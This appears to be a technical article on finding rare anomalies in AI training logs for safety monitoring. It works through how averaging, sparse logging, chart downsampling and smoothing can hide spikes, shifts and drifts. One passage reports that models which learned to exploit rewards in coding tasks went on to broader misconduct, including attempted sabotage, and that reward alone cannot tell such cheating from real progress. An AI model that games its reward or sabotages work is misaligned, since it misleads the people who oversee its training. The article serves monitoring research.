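# Detecting rare anomalies in AI training-run telemetry for safety monitoring

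## What a training run records and what counts as an anomaly

Training-run telemetry is the numbers that software logs while a machine-learning model trains: the size of the model's errors, the size of the corrections made to it, and various measurements of its internal signals. A large run logs hundreds of thousands of rows of these numbers. Engineers read the log to see whether training is going well. Because the log also records how the model developed throughout training, a safety monitor might search it for moments when something unusual happened to the model. Such moments are rare and often brief. Raw logs are jagged and hard to compare, so people smooth, align and rescale them before looking at them, which can erase the moments a monitor needs to find.

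### One step of training

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which turn a piece of text into a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps. In each step the software takes a batch of text, computes the model's probabilities for each next token, and scores them against the tokens that actually follow. That score is the loss. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, give the standard form, cross-entropy. For a single token it comes down to

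loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token).

The loss on a token is 0 if the model assigns the correct token a probability of 1, and about 0.69 if it assigns a probability of one half. The log usually records the average loss over the whole batch.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) published the training logs of six open language models. The largest has 375 billion parameters and trained for 450,000 steps, each on about 33.6 million tokens in roughly 4,100 sequences. At one point in the first phase of training, its loss was about 0.89, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the correct tokens was around 0.41.

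After computing the loss, the training program computes the gradient, which has one entry for each parameter. Each entry measures how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. An optimizer, usually a version of the Adam algorithm, then moves all the parameters a little in a direction that should lower the loss. Storing 375 billion entries at every step is impractical, so the log records the gradient norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, a gradient with two entries, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5.

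Very large gradients can damage a model, so most recipes clip them. When the norm exceeds a limit, the software shrinks every entry by the same factor, which preserves the direction. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Whether the norm is logged before or after clipping matters. The K2 Team logged it before clipping, which acted on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase. If they had logged it afterwards, the logged norm for each of those steps would have been exactly 1, whether the gradient was slightly too large or a thousand times too large.

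The learning rate sets how far the parameters move in each step, and it follows a schedule. *K2-V2* (2025), on the K2 Team's earlier 70-billion-parameter model, describes a rate that fell along a cosine curve to a hundredth of its peak. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil-first model, describes another common schedule, with a short warmup, a long constant stretch, and a fall only at the end. The schedule bends the loss curve even in a normal run.

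The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the model from which training can resume. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps. After a crash or a bad stretch, engineers go back to a checkpoint and rerun the steps that followed it, so a raw log can hold several versions of the same step, some from branches the engineers later discarded.

Logs may also include statistics on activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes activations by their root mean square, a measure of typical size. Chen and colleagues track the norm of the output logits, the last layer's raw scores before conversion into probabilities.

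### What reinforcement learning adds

Many developers follow this first stage with reinforcement learning. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model (here called the policy) generates complete responses, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm updates the model to raise the expected reward. The score can come from human preferences, another AI system or an executable test. The log then also includes the reward, usually along with two further quantities.

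Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens: H = −Σ p ln p. A policy that splits its probability evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and one that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training on random rewards, warns that low entropy does not show whether the likely answers are correct.

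KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the starting model:

KL = Σ p ln(p / p_ref).

The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference agree. If the reference gives two tokens 0.5 each and the policy now gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward because a policy that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit the errors in it.

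The meaning of a KL value depends on the reference model. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training in successive rounds, each starting from the last checkpoint of the round before. The final KL fell from 0.310 to 0.066 over four rounds. Because each round measured KL from the previous round's model, the policy could still have been moving further from the original model while the recorded KL fell.

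### Baseline, noise and anomaly

It helps to write a logged quantity y at step t as a sum:

y(t) = baseline(t) + noise(t) + anomaly(t).

The baseline is the value one would expect at that step, given the schedule, the data and the progress so far. Noise is ordinary fluctuation. The anomaly term is zero almost all the time. Only the sum appears in the log, so an analyst has to estimate the baseline, either from the run's own recent history or from other runs. What remains after subtracting that estimate is the residual. Dividing the residual by a median-based estimate of normal fluctuation gives a robust z-score, "robust" because a few extreme values barely affect the yardstick. (For quantities that vary by large factors, such as the gradient norm, the sum often fits better after taking logarithms.)

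Much of the noise comes from the batches, since some text is harder to predict than other text, and some of the noise comes from the machines. Xia and colleagues repeated the same small training runs without any faults and found that the losses of two runs could differ at a given step by up to 0.009 for one model and 0.003 for another.

Whether a value is unusual depends on the baseline. A loss of 1.10 was normal for the largest K2-Horizon model at the start of its second phase, when the data had changed. A few thousand steps earlier, the baseline was 0.88 with fluctuations of about 0.012, so the same loss would have exceeded the baseline by about 18 times the size of those fluctuations. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) uses the term contextual anomaly for a value that is unusual only compared with neighboring values.

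### The forms an anomaly can take

A spike is a sharp rise that lasts from one step to a few hundred and then recedes. The largest K2-Horizon model had a one-step spike in its first phase, when the loss reached 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89. The residual of 0.18 was about 15 times the usual fluctuation of 0.012, and training continued unaffected. In a larger excursion in the same phase, the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It had still not returned to baseline 433 steps after the excursion began, when that branch of the run ended. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint, and the replay passed the same steps without trouble. *K2-V2* distinguishes narrow spikes, which often correct themselves, from wide ones, which may call for a rollback.

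A level shift is a sudden change that does not recede. The loss shifted from 0.88 to 1.10 between the two K2-Horizon phases, then resumed its slow decline from the new level. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports unplanned shifts, described as "irreversible steps", in the training loss of a chemistry model, after which the run continued but failed to converge. A shift can also be too small to notice at any single step. For example, the loss might rise by 0.006, half the size of a usual fluctuation, and stay there. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging over 100 steps reduces the noise to a tenth of its single-step level, or 0.0012, and the shift is then five times as large as the noise.

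A drift develops gradually. If each step adds 0.00001 to the residual, the loss is 0.1 too high after 10,000 steps. That is more than eight times the usual fluctuation, although each step added less than a thousandth of that fluctuation. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models with different learning rates. The losses in each pair were nearly the same for most of training, until the model with the higher rate stopped improving and slowly got worse without recovering. As it got worse, the norm of its output logits grew faster and faster. Not every slow change is a drift. The gradient norm in the K2-V2 run rose until the middle of training and then fell, and whether this counts as a drift depends on what course one expected. The model's developers call the late fall nonstandard and do not explain it.

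A loss curve can be anomalous as a whole even when each of its values is normal. For example, nine runs might have losses between 2.9 and 3.1 at step 1,000 and between 1.9 and 2.1 at step 10,000, with each run keeping its place in the order. A tenth run starts at the top of this range and finishes at the bottom. Checking each step separately would not flag it, because its loss always stays within the range of the others, but it fell by 1.2 while the others fell by about 1.0. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2021) reviews a classification of such differences between whole sequences, in which an odd shape is a separate type from a shifted curve or one with unusual amplitude.

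An anomaly can also affect only a subset of the data. Suppose a K2-Horizon batch has 4,100 sequences, and the loss jumps by 0.5 on the 41 (1%) that contain one kind of text. This would be a drastic change for that kind of text, but it would raise the batch average by only 0.005, which is well inside the noise.

### Anomalies, noise and outliers

Foorthuis recalls a distinction between weak outliers, which are noise from ordinary statistical variation, and strong outliers, which a different mechanism may have produced. Both lie far from the other values, but only strong outliers count as anomalies here, because an anomaly is defined by what produced it.

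Outliers and anomalies often don't coincide. If noise followed a normal distribution exactly, a healthy run of 450,000 steps would still contain about 600 steps more than three standard deviations above the baseline. Those steps are outliers but not anomalies. The shift of 0.006 is an anomaly that contains no outliers. Because the log does not record what caused a value, a large z-score is evidence of an anomaly but not proof of one.

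### Three causes that can look alike

Some departures have a benign explanation in the run's own settings and should be filtered out first. When the last stage of *Agaram 2.5B*'s training began, the loss dropped just as the learning rate started to fall, the data mix changed and the context grew longer, so the curve cannot show how much each change contributed. *COPUS* (2026), a system that changes the batch size during training, produces brief loss spikes at each change because Adam scales its steps by a running estimate of recent gradient sizes, which is out of date for the next few steps.

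Once planned changes are ruled out, the first explanation to check is a fault. Hardware sometimes returns a wrong result without any error message, a problem called silent data corruption. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that it can look like harmless noise, cause short spikes in loss and gradient norm, or push the parameters permanently off course. The size of the visible disturbance doesn't reliably indicate the harm. When Xia and colleagues injected errors into two small models, faults in some components changed the loss sharply, but the effect then faded. Faults in the query and key signals, which determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end.

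Numerical rounding can do similar damage on sound hardware. Chen and colleagues trace their slow divergences to rounding error in the last layer, and lower precision made them happen sooner. Bad data or the optimizer can also be at fault. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes a small model with seven loss spikes, each following a steady decay in Adam's estimate of gradient size.

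A learning event is a quick change in what the model can do that isn't caused by a fault. The best-known case is grokking, in which a model memorizes its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly succeeds. Grokking appears as a level shift in a log of test accuracy. Learning events may leave little trace in other metrics, particularly when they involve a narrow skill that has little effect on the average loss. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained models on the same arithmetic examples and changed only their order. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% accuracy on new problems, while constant reshuffling led to 0.30%. Gradient statistics within a batch did not distinguish structured order from random order.

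The remaining cause, a change in behavior that matters for safety, is the one a safety monitor is ultimately meant to detect. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which models that learned to exploit the reward in coding tasks went on to broader misconduct, including attempted sabotage. The reward log alone may not reveal such a change, because reward rises both when a model masters a task and when it finds a way to cheat. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, the average internal reward climbed from 0.24 to 0.66 over four rounds while scores on outside tests collapsed. Verma's field guide to failed runs, *What Broke & Why* (2026), lists rising reward with falling evaluation scores as a symptom.

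A monitor therefore has to preserve the form of an anomaly long enough for someone to investigate its cause, and every operation on the log affects these forms differently. Foorthuis gives the simple case of differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one. The shift from 0.88 to 1.10 becomes one isolated value of 0.22, which is easy to find. The single-step spike of 0.18 becomes a rise and an equal fall. The drift of 0.00001 per step becomes a constant 0.00001, which is practically undetectable because differencing raises the noise from 0.012 to about 0.017. Averaging, smoothing, alignment and rescaling should also be checked for which kinds of anomaly survive them and how large those anomalies must be.

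## What averaging and sparse logging remove before any analysis

Training software averages the loss over millions of tokens before writing it to the log. Many logs keep only some steps, and the charts engineers look at show only part of the log. Any of these reductions can hide an anomaly before anyone smooths a curve or sets a threshold.

### Averaging over tokens and devices

Many processors share each batch of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, which holds 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens. They compute the losses on their own sequences, and the software combines the results into one number. If a fraction p of the tokens becomes harder to predict by D nats (the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms) and nothing else changes, the mean rises by

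ΔL = pD.

*K2-V2* flags a step as a spike when its loss is more than five typical fluctuations above the recent median. This model's loss usually fluctuates by 0.012, so the threshold is a rise of 0.06. A rise of 5 nats in a token's loss makes the correct token about 150 times less likely, but it would cross the threshold only if it affected 0.06/5 = 1.2% of the step's tokens, or about 400,000. A rise of 0.5 nats would have to affect 12%.

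Chen and colleagues found that a few tokens with losses above 100 nats accounted for most of each brief loss spike in small models. Leaving out as little as 0.2% of the tokens removed the major spikes, but it also made the model learn less well. That fits the formula, since 0.2% of tokens at 100 nats add 0.2 nats to the mean. The highest loss was 610 nats, when the model had to complete the word "Commandery" and put nearly all its probability on a wrong ending. One such token would raise the mean by 0.002 nats in a batch of 262,144 tokens, the usual size in these experiments, and by 0.00002 nats in a K2-Horizon batch.

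Larger batches make some anomalies easier to see and others harder. If values vary independently across tokens, quadrupling the batch halves the noise in the mean, so an event that affects a fixed share of the text becomes twice as visible. But a single corrupted document then shifts the mean only a quarter as much, so it becomes half as visible.

Averaging over devices can hide a hardware fault in the same way. Suppose 1,024 devices each process four of the 4,096 sequences, and a fault raises the loss on one device by 5 nats. The overall mean rises by 0.005, less than half its usual fluctuation. That device's own average usually fluctuates by about 0.38, about 32 times as much as the overall mean, but the 5-nat rise would still be 13 times that fluctuation.

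The way the software combines values can also shift a logged metric when the model has not changed. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a shift in an auxiliary loss after training switched to half as many device groups, each processing a separate part of the batch. The software computes this loss from a running average of how many tokens go to each of the model's specialized subnetworks. With fewer groups, each one handled more small batches per step, so the running average came closer to the true distribution before it reset. Logs should therefore also record changes in the hardware layout.

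One way to reduce the information lost to averaging is to log separate means for known kinds of text. Suppose code makes up 1% of the tokens. The mean over code is about 10 times as noisy as the overall mean, because it covers a hundredth as many tokens, but a rise confined to code appears in it at 100 times the size. The smallest detectable rise in code therefore falls from 6 nats to 0.6. This only works if someone picks the right groups in advance.

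### Abrupt learning under a smooth average

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such groups automatically. They argue that a model learns through many sudden improvements, or breakthroughs, and that averaging blends these into a smooth curve. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), splits each change in loss by example and by the direction in which the parameters moved.

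The split by direction is there because one example may depend on several skills, so that even its own loss curve conceals separate changes. Suppose an example's loss falls by 2 nats per unit of movement in direction A and rises by 3 per unit in direction B. If training moves the parameters by 0.1 in A and 0.06 in B, the two contributions are −0.20 and +0.18, but the example's loss changes by only −0.02. POLCA estimates each contribution as

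slope of the example's loss along the direction × distance the parameters moved along it,

plus a correction for curvature. To choose the directions, the researchers went through a series of checkpoints and found where the average loss curved most sharply, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones. They dropped directions along which the average loss rose over the whole of training, since these mostly reflect oscillation. They then added up each example's contributions over time and grouped examples whose curves had similar shapes.

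They first tried this on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but not the cases that required carrying a 1. At best, 51% of the tokens in a group involved a carry, compared with 97% in POLCA's best group. This comparison somewhat favors POLCA, because it grouped the tokens separately for each of up to 50 directions and so had more chances to produce a pure group. The researchers also measured the share of all groups whose sharpest change began, on average, after step 1,000, when the total loss had flattened. The share was zero for ordinary loss curves, 35.5% for POLCA and 3.1% for random directions, so finding late breakthroughs depends heavily on which directions one examines.

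In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, many of the groups matched grammatical constructions. One group contained noun phrases that rename a preceding noun, as in "my brother, a doctor", and another contained similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Along one direction, the loss fell on one of these two groups and rose on the other, so an average over both would show only the net change.

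POLCA is better suited to studying a run afterwards than to monitoring it live. In their arithmetic experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured loss contributions every 20 steps. The K2 Team saved checkpoints about every 250 steps and usually kept only one per 5,000 steps long term. Kangaslahti and colleagues name checkpoint frequency and the compute needed to calculate the directions as the main obstacles to using POLCA on larger models. They studied ordinary learning and did not test whether the method finds faults or harmful behavior.

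There is evidence of similar steps in larger models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, carried out more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters and followed the losses of individual tokens in a fixed validation set. A token's loss typically stayed high, dropped over a limited stretch of training and then stayed low. They described each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

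ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ / (1 + exp(λ(t − τ))).

Here Δ is the size of the drop, τ is the time when the drop is half complete, and λ is its sharpness. The rate at which the loss falls is then a pulse centered on τ. When the researchers grouped tokens by τ and shifted the pulses to a common center, the pulses had nearly the same shape, g. The fall of the total loss is therefore approximately a convolution, meaning a sum of shifted copies of one pulse:

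−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(t − τ) dτ,

where p(τ) is the distribution of learning times. The model learns many tokens early and fewer and fewer later, so the sum declines smoothly although each token's loss drops in a step. This reconstruction closely matched the measured rate in the main runs. It also held up in four tests on a small model with different data and tokenizers, with R² between 0.955 and 0.988.

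A sigmoid with a small λ also fits a gradual decline, so a good sigmoid fit does not prove that learning is sudden. A single sigmoid captures only one main drop per token, while POLCA searches for several. Both studies still support the main conclusion for monitoring, that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes. The median drop in the main run was about 0.8 nats. If a model learned 1% of its tokens in a single step, drops of that size would lower the mean by 0.008 nats, which is less than the K2-Horizon noise.

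In another experiment, closer to a monitor's problem, Wang and colleagues took a model partway through training on synthetic arithmetic and replaced the answers in 5% of the remaining training data with random wrong ones. When they corrupted examples that an earlier run had never learned, the validation loss over the next 10,000 steps was almost the same as without the corruption. When they corrupted examples the model had learned early, it forgot some of what it had learned and the validation loss rose. The same amount of bad data could be obvious or nearly invisible in the validation loss, depending on what the model had already learned.

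Tracking the loss on each token in a fixed set takes little compute or storage. Evaluating a million tokens every 250 steps would add about 0.01% to the number of tokens the largest K2-Horizon model processed. Storing each loss in two bytes would take 3.6 gigabytes over 450,000 steps. However, the set can reveal changes only in the kinds of text it contains.

### Logging only some of the steps

Suppose the software logs every n-th step, and an event lasting d steps begins at a random moment. The log will include at least part of the event with probability d/n, or with certainty if d is at least n. Logging every tenth step therefore records a one-step event 10% of the time and part of a four-step event 40% of the time. Real spikes can be this short, since those in *COPUS* all receded within a few steps. Even when the log includes a four-step event, it contains only one of the four values,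 which may not be the peak. If a run has 20 separate one-step spikes, the log will contain two of them on average, with a 12% chance of containing none.

This formula does not apply to events that recur at regular intervals. A fault that disturbs the first step after every checkpoint might affect steps 251, 501, 751 and so on, and a log of every tenth step (10, 20, 30 and so on) would miss them all. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes a real case of regular events, in which duplicated text at roughly the same position in each of 16 data files produced 16 evenly spaced dips in the loss per training phase.

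A level shift can still be detected with sparse logging, but it takes longer. If every step is logged, a shift of 0.006 is five times the noise in the average after 100 steps. If only every tenth step is logged, those 100 steps give ten values, the noise in their average is 0.0038, and the shift is only 1.6 times as large. It would take 1,000 steps to get back to five times the noise.

Some software instead logs the mean of each window of n steps. Every step contributes, but a one-step spike shrinks to 1/n of its height, while independent noise shrinks only to 1/√n. In a ten-step mean, the one-step K2-Horizon spike of 0.18 would fall from 15 times the noise to 4.7 times the reduced noise, just below the threshold of five. A four-step rise of the same height would be 19 times the reduced noise if it fell within one window and 9.5 times if it were split evenly between two. Window means therefore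 make long events easier to detect than short ones, as does the smoothing that analysts apply later.

### What charts leave out

TensorBoard, a widely used viewer for training logs, can leave a spike off a chart even when the log contains it. To fit long series into memory, it uses reservoir sampling, which keeps a fixed number of values from each series and gives every value an equal chance of being kept. The default in TensorBoard's source code is 1,000 values per series. If a run logged all 450,000 steps, a one-step spike would have a 0.2% chance of appearing on the chart. The large K2-Horizon excursion, which had 151 steps above a loss of 2, would have about a 29% chance of leaving at least one of those values on the chart.

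TensorBoard's sample changes as the run continues, so a spike can appear on the chart and later vanish. This happened to a user who posted the question *tensorboard doesnt show all data points*, and the peaks were also missing from the exported data. Users can raise the sample limit with the setting "samples_per_plugin" or read the original log files, which still contain every logged value.

TensorBoard can also discard data when training restarts. If it finds a record that training restarted from step a, it drops the values logged before the restart for steps after a, unless the user turns this off. This keeps abandoned branches off the chart, but it also removes any severe spike that caused the restart.

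Weights & Biases (W&B) is a hosted service for logging and charting runs. By default, W&B divides the horizontal axis into buckets and draws the line through the last value in each. It also computes each bucket's minimum and maximum, but these appear only if the user turns on shading. If a chart has 1,000 buckets for 450,000 steps, the line passes through a one-step spike only if the spike is the last of the 450 steps in its bucket. An older version of W&B's documentation page *Point aggregation* lists each bucket's average instead of its last value. Averaging over 450 steps would reduce a spike of 0.18 to 0.0004.

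Users can see every value by zooming in far enough, but they have to know where to look. A faster mode, which W&B warns can omit spikes, plots 1,500 random points. A W&B support page advises users to log fewer than 10,000 points per metric to keep charts responsive. For a run of 450,000 steps, that means logging about one step in 45, which catches a one-step event about 2% of the time. Users who have logged every step can still download the complete history through W&B's API.

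Downsampling can preserve spikes. Pluto, an experiment tracker from Trainy, by default plots each bucket's mean inside a band from the bucket's minimum to its maximum. The default decimation method in Chart.js, a general charting library, also keeps extremes, according to its *Data Decimation* documentation. Both approaches draw far fewer points than the log contains and still show that a spike occurred.

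### What to store beside the mean

Engineers have little reason to skip steps when logging a single metric, since 450,000 losses at four bytes each take up 1.8 megabytes. Storage starts to matter when they log statistics for every layer, because 10,000 series of that length would take 18 gigabytes. Keeping only the mean, minimum, maximum and count for every 100 steps would reduce this to 0.72 gigabytes.

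The maximum preserves the full height of a one-step spike, and the minimum preserves the full depth of a sudden dip, such as one from duplicated data. The count is the number of values in the window, which is needed to detect missing steps and to combine windows of different sizes correctly. A spike of 15 standard deviations stands out in the maximum, but one of 3 does not, because the maximum of 100 healthy values is typically already about 2.5 standard deviations above the baseline. The maximum also doesn't show when in the window the spike occurred or how long it lasted. Storing the step number of the maximum and the number of steps above a threshold would add this information, but would require two more values per window.

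The minimum and maximum are less useful for the tokens within a single step. Among 33 million tokens, some will be almost perfectly predictable and others nearly impossible to predict, so the minimum loss is always close to zero and the maximum is erratic. Counting the tokens above a fixed loss works better. Suppose 3,600 tokens per batch normally have losses above 20 nats. If they occur independently, the count has a standard deviation of about 60, so an extra 300 would be a five-standard-deviation event. Those 300 tokens are less than 0.001% of the batch, whereas a 5-nat rise had to affect 1.2% of it to show up in the mean. In practice, difficult tokens cluster in the same documents, so the count would fluctuate more and the advantage would be smaller.

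The table compares what could be stored at every step of a run like K2-Horizon's largest, at four bytes per number unless stated otherwise.

| Stored at each step | Size over 450,000 steps | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1.8 MB | Hides changes in small groups of tokens |
| Mean, minimum, maximum and count | 7.2 MB | Token extremes are erratic even in healthy training |
| Histogram of token losses, 50 bins | 90 MB | Does not show which text changed |
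| Mean loss of each of 4,096 sequences | 7.4 GB | Blurs changes within a sequence |
| Loss of every token, at two bytes each | 30 TB | Takes up far more space |

A histogram can miss a change in which one group of tokens becomes harder and another becomes easier by the same amount. Sequence means can reveal it if the groups are in different sequences and the log identifies each sequence.

Engineers can also recompute token losses later. *TokenSmith* (2025) describes software that retrieves the training batch for a given step number. The developers of the OLMo language models traced loss spikes to sequences with repeated phrases by inspecting training batches. Running a batch through a nearby checkpoint gives approximate losses for every token, and replaying the training steps in between brings them closer to the original values. Engineers have to do this before a storage policy like the K2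 Team's deletes the nearby checkpoints, and they first need a reason to inspect that step.

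## What smoothing does to a spike, a shift and a drift

Smoothing replaces each logged value with a summary of the values in a window of nearby steps. The window moves forward one step at a time, so the smoothed curve still has a value for every step and looks like a cleaner copy of the log. Smoothing removes most of the noise, but it may also remove a short spike.

Whether an anomaly is still detectable after smoothing depends on its remaining height relative to the remaining noise. The one-step *K2-Horizon* spike was 0.18 high with noise of 0.012, a z-score of 15. If smoothing cut both to a tenth, the spike would be just as detectable, because the alarm threshold could shrink by the same factor. The calculations below assume that the noise is independent from step to step and that the baseline is nearly flat across the window.

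### Moving averages

Many smoothers are weighted averages,

s(t) = Σ wⱼ y(t − j),

with weights that add up to 1. As a one-step spike of height A passes through the window, the smoothed curve rises by at most A times the largest weight. The variances of independent values add, each multiplied by its squared weight, so noise of size σ becomes σ√(Σ wⱼ²).

A moving average gives n values the same weight, 1/n, so it lowers the z-score of a one-step spike by a factor of √n, just as logging window means does. *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion* (2026), a study of diffusion models trained on text, plots each loss as the average of the current value and the previous 24 to make the trend readable. The same filter would reduce the K2-Horizon spike to 0.0072 and the noise to 0.0024, so the z-score would fall from 15 to 3, below an alarm threshold of 5.

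An exponential moving average (EMA) needs no fixed window. It mixes each new value into the previous average with a weight a between 0 and 1:

s(t) = a·y(t) + (1 − a)·s(t − 1).

Written out, the weights are a, a(1 − a), a(1 − a)² and so on back in time. The largest is a, so a one-step spike keeps a fraction a of its height. The squared weights form a geometric series that adds up to a²/(1 − (1 − a)²) = a/(2 − a), which Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, use to set alarm limits for factory processes. Dividing the height left by the noise left gives

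z after smoothing = z·a / √(a/(2 − a)) = z·√(a(2 − a)).

Suppose the weight of a value halves every 50 steps. Then (1 − a)⁵⁰ = 1/2, so a = 0.0138. Smoothing shrinks the K2-Horizon spike from 0.18 to 0.0025 and the noise from 0.012 to 0.0010. This multiplies z by √(a(2 − a)) = 0.165, reducing it from 15 to about 2.5. In a healthy run with normally distributed noise, about one smoothed value in 150 is at least that high, so the spike no longer stands out.

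The same filter makes a lasting shift of 0.006, or half the noise, easier to see. The EMA gradually reaches the new level, so it eventually shows the full shift with a twelfth of the noise, and z rises from 0.5 to about 6. Smoothing also helps with a drift. If the loss moves away from a known baseline by 0.00001 per step, the raw residual takes 6,000 steps to reach five times its own noise, while the smoothed residual takes about 570.

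These gains shrink if the noise is correlated. If neighboring values have a correlation of 0.5 that fades geometrically with distance, the EMA leaves about 1.7 times as much noise as it would without correlation, and the shift's z-score is 3.5 instead of 6.

Someone reading a chart may not know how strong the smoothing is, because it can change with the plotted range. Weights & Biases' *Smooth line plots* describes a default EMA whose decay depends on distance as a share of that range. A setting with a half-life of 50 steps on a 5,000-step chart therefore has a half-life of 4,500 steps on a 450,000-step chart. The K2-Horizon spike would have a z of about 0.3 on the longer chart's smoothed line, even if that chart included every step. By default, the chart also shows the original data as a faint line in the background.

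### Fitting a curve

A Savitzky–Golay filter fits a low-degree polynomial to the values in a window by least squares and takes the height of the polynomial at the center. It follows a curved baseline or a broad peak better than a moving average of the same length. For a quadratic and a window of n = 2m + 1 steps, the weight of the central value is

w₀ = 3(3m² + 3m − 1) / ((2m − 1)(2m + 1)(2m + 3)) ≈ 9/(4n).

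In a least-squares fit, the squared weights also add up to w₀, so smoothing reduces the spike's height to A·w₀, the noise to σ√w₀, and z to z√w₀. With a 51-step window, w₀ is 0.044 and the K2-Horizon spike's z falls to 3.2, compared with 2.1 under a 51-step moving average. The weights near the edges of the window are negative, so the spike also produces two false dips, about 25 steps before and after it, each up to 0.005 deep, or nearly twice the remaining noise.

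A penalized spline fits one flexible curve to the whole log and charges it for bending. Mulder, Lagendijk and Vos (2026), in *Resolving features and derivatives in noisy data using weighted Whittaker–Henderson smoothing*, describe a closely related method that works directly on the logged steps. It chooses the smoothed values s to minimize

Σ (y(t) − s(t))² + α Σ (s(t + 1) − 2s(t) + s(t − 1))².

The first sum measures the distance from the data and the second measures bending, so a larger α gives a smoother curve. Away from the ends of the log, each point on the curve is again a weighted average of the data. Mulder and colleagues' formula for the weights gives a central weight of w₀ = 0.354/α^(1/4), and the squared weights add up to 3w₀/4. Smoothing therefore reduces a one-step spike's z-score from z to z√(4w₀/3). With α at one million, the spike keeps 1.1% of its height, the noise falls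 to 9% of its original level, and a z-score of 15 becomes 1.8.

The bending penalty flattens spikes strongly because a one-step spike is almost all bending. The usual statistical model behind such fits also has no separate term for a brief, real event. Gertheiss, Rügamer and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Data Analysis*, write each observed curve as a smooth function plus independent noise. They also warn that analysts often treat the smoothed curve as if it were the data and ignore the uncertainty of the fit.

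Chemists have the same problem with narrow peaks in spectra. Ozawa, Itakura and Ono (2023), in *Locally Self-Adjustive Smoothing for Measurement Noise Reduction*, built a penalized smoother that smooths less where the data bends sharply. It kept sharp peaks that the standard version flattened. But it did worse than the standard methods on the noisiest of the more finely sampled simulated data, probably because it preserved noise as if it were peaks.

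### The running median

A running median replaces each value with the middle value of its sorted window. For the five losses 0.88, 0.90, 1.07, 0.89 and 0.88, the mean is 0.924 and the median is 0.89. The median would still be 0.89 if the 1.07 spike had reached 100. Two high values out of five would also change the median little, but three would make the middle value a high one.

A running median with a window of 2m + 1 steps removes any spike of up to m steps, however tall, though the spike can still raise the median. *Tutorial on running median subtraction filter* (Sen, Sarantsev and colleagues, 2024) explains that adding a spike can push the median up to the next value in the sorted list, but making the spike taller has no further effect. In a 201-step window with the K2-Horizon noise, this would raise the median by about 0.00015. A spike that fills almost half the window can raise the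 median to the highest ordinary value, but no further.

The K2 Team draws a 201-step running median over the raw loss in one of its charts. The median alone would hide every spike of 100 steps or fewer, though not the excursion that stayed above a loss of 2 for 151 steps. Most spikes are far shorter. Half of the spike episodes that *K2-Horizon* counts in the first phase of the largest model's final training history lasted four steps or fewer, so a nine-step median would remove that half.

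For normally distributed noise and a long window, a moving median leaves noise of about 1.25σ/√n, which is 25% more than a moving average of the same length. The median keeps a level shift sharp, where an average would turn it into a ramp, but only when the shift is large compared with the noise (Arias-Castro and Donoho, 2009). The planned jump between the two K2-Horizon phases was about 18 times the noise, so a median would keep it sharp. It would blur a shift of half the noise about as much as an average does. *Does median filtering truly preserve edges better than linear filtering?*, the same 2009 paper, proves that applying a narrow median and then a much wider one reduces the worst-case error faster, as the data grows, than a single median or an average does.

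The table compares the filters at settings that all reduce the noise from 0.012 to about 0.001. A lasting shift of 0.006 would eventually reach a z of about 6 under each filter.

| Filter | Setting | Height left of the 0.18 spike | z of the spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.18 | 15 |
| Exponential moving average | Half-life of 50 steps | 0.0025 | 2.5 |
| Penalized smoother | α = 2.1 million | 0.0017 | 1.7 |
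| Moving average | 145 steps | 0.0012 | 1.2 |
| Savitzky–Golay, quadratic | 325 steps | 0.0012 | 1.2 |
| Running median | 227 steps | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |

The Savitzky–Golay filter loses its advantage over a moving average here because it needs a window more than twice as long to remove the same amount of noise. The EMA does best because it gives the newest value a large weight, but it still reduces the spike's z-score by five sixths.

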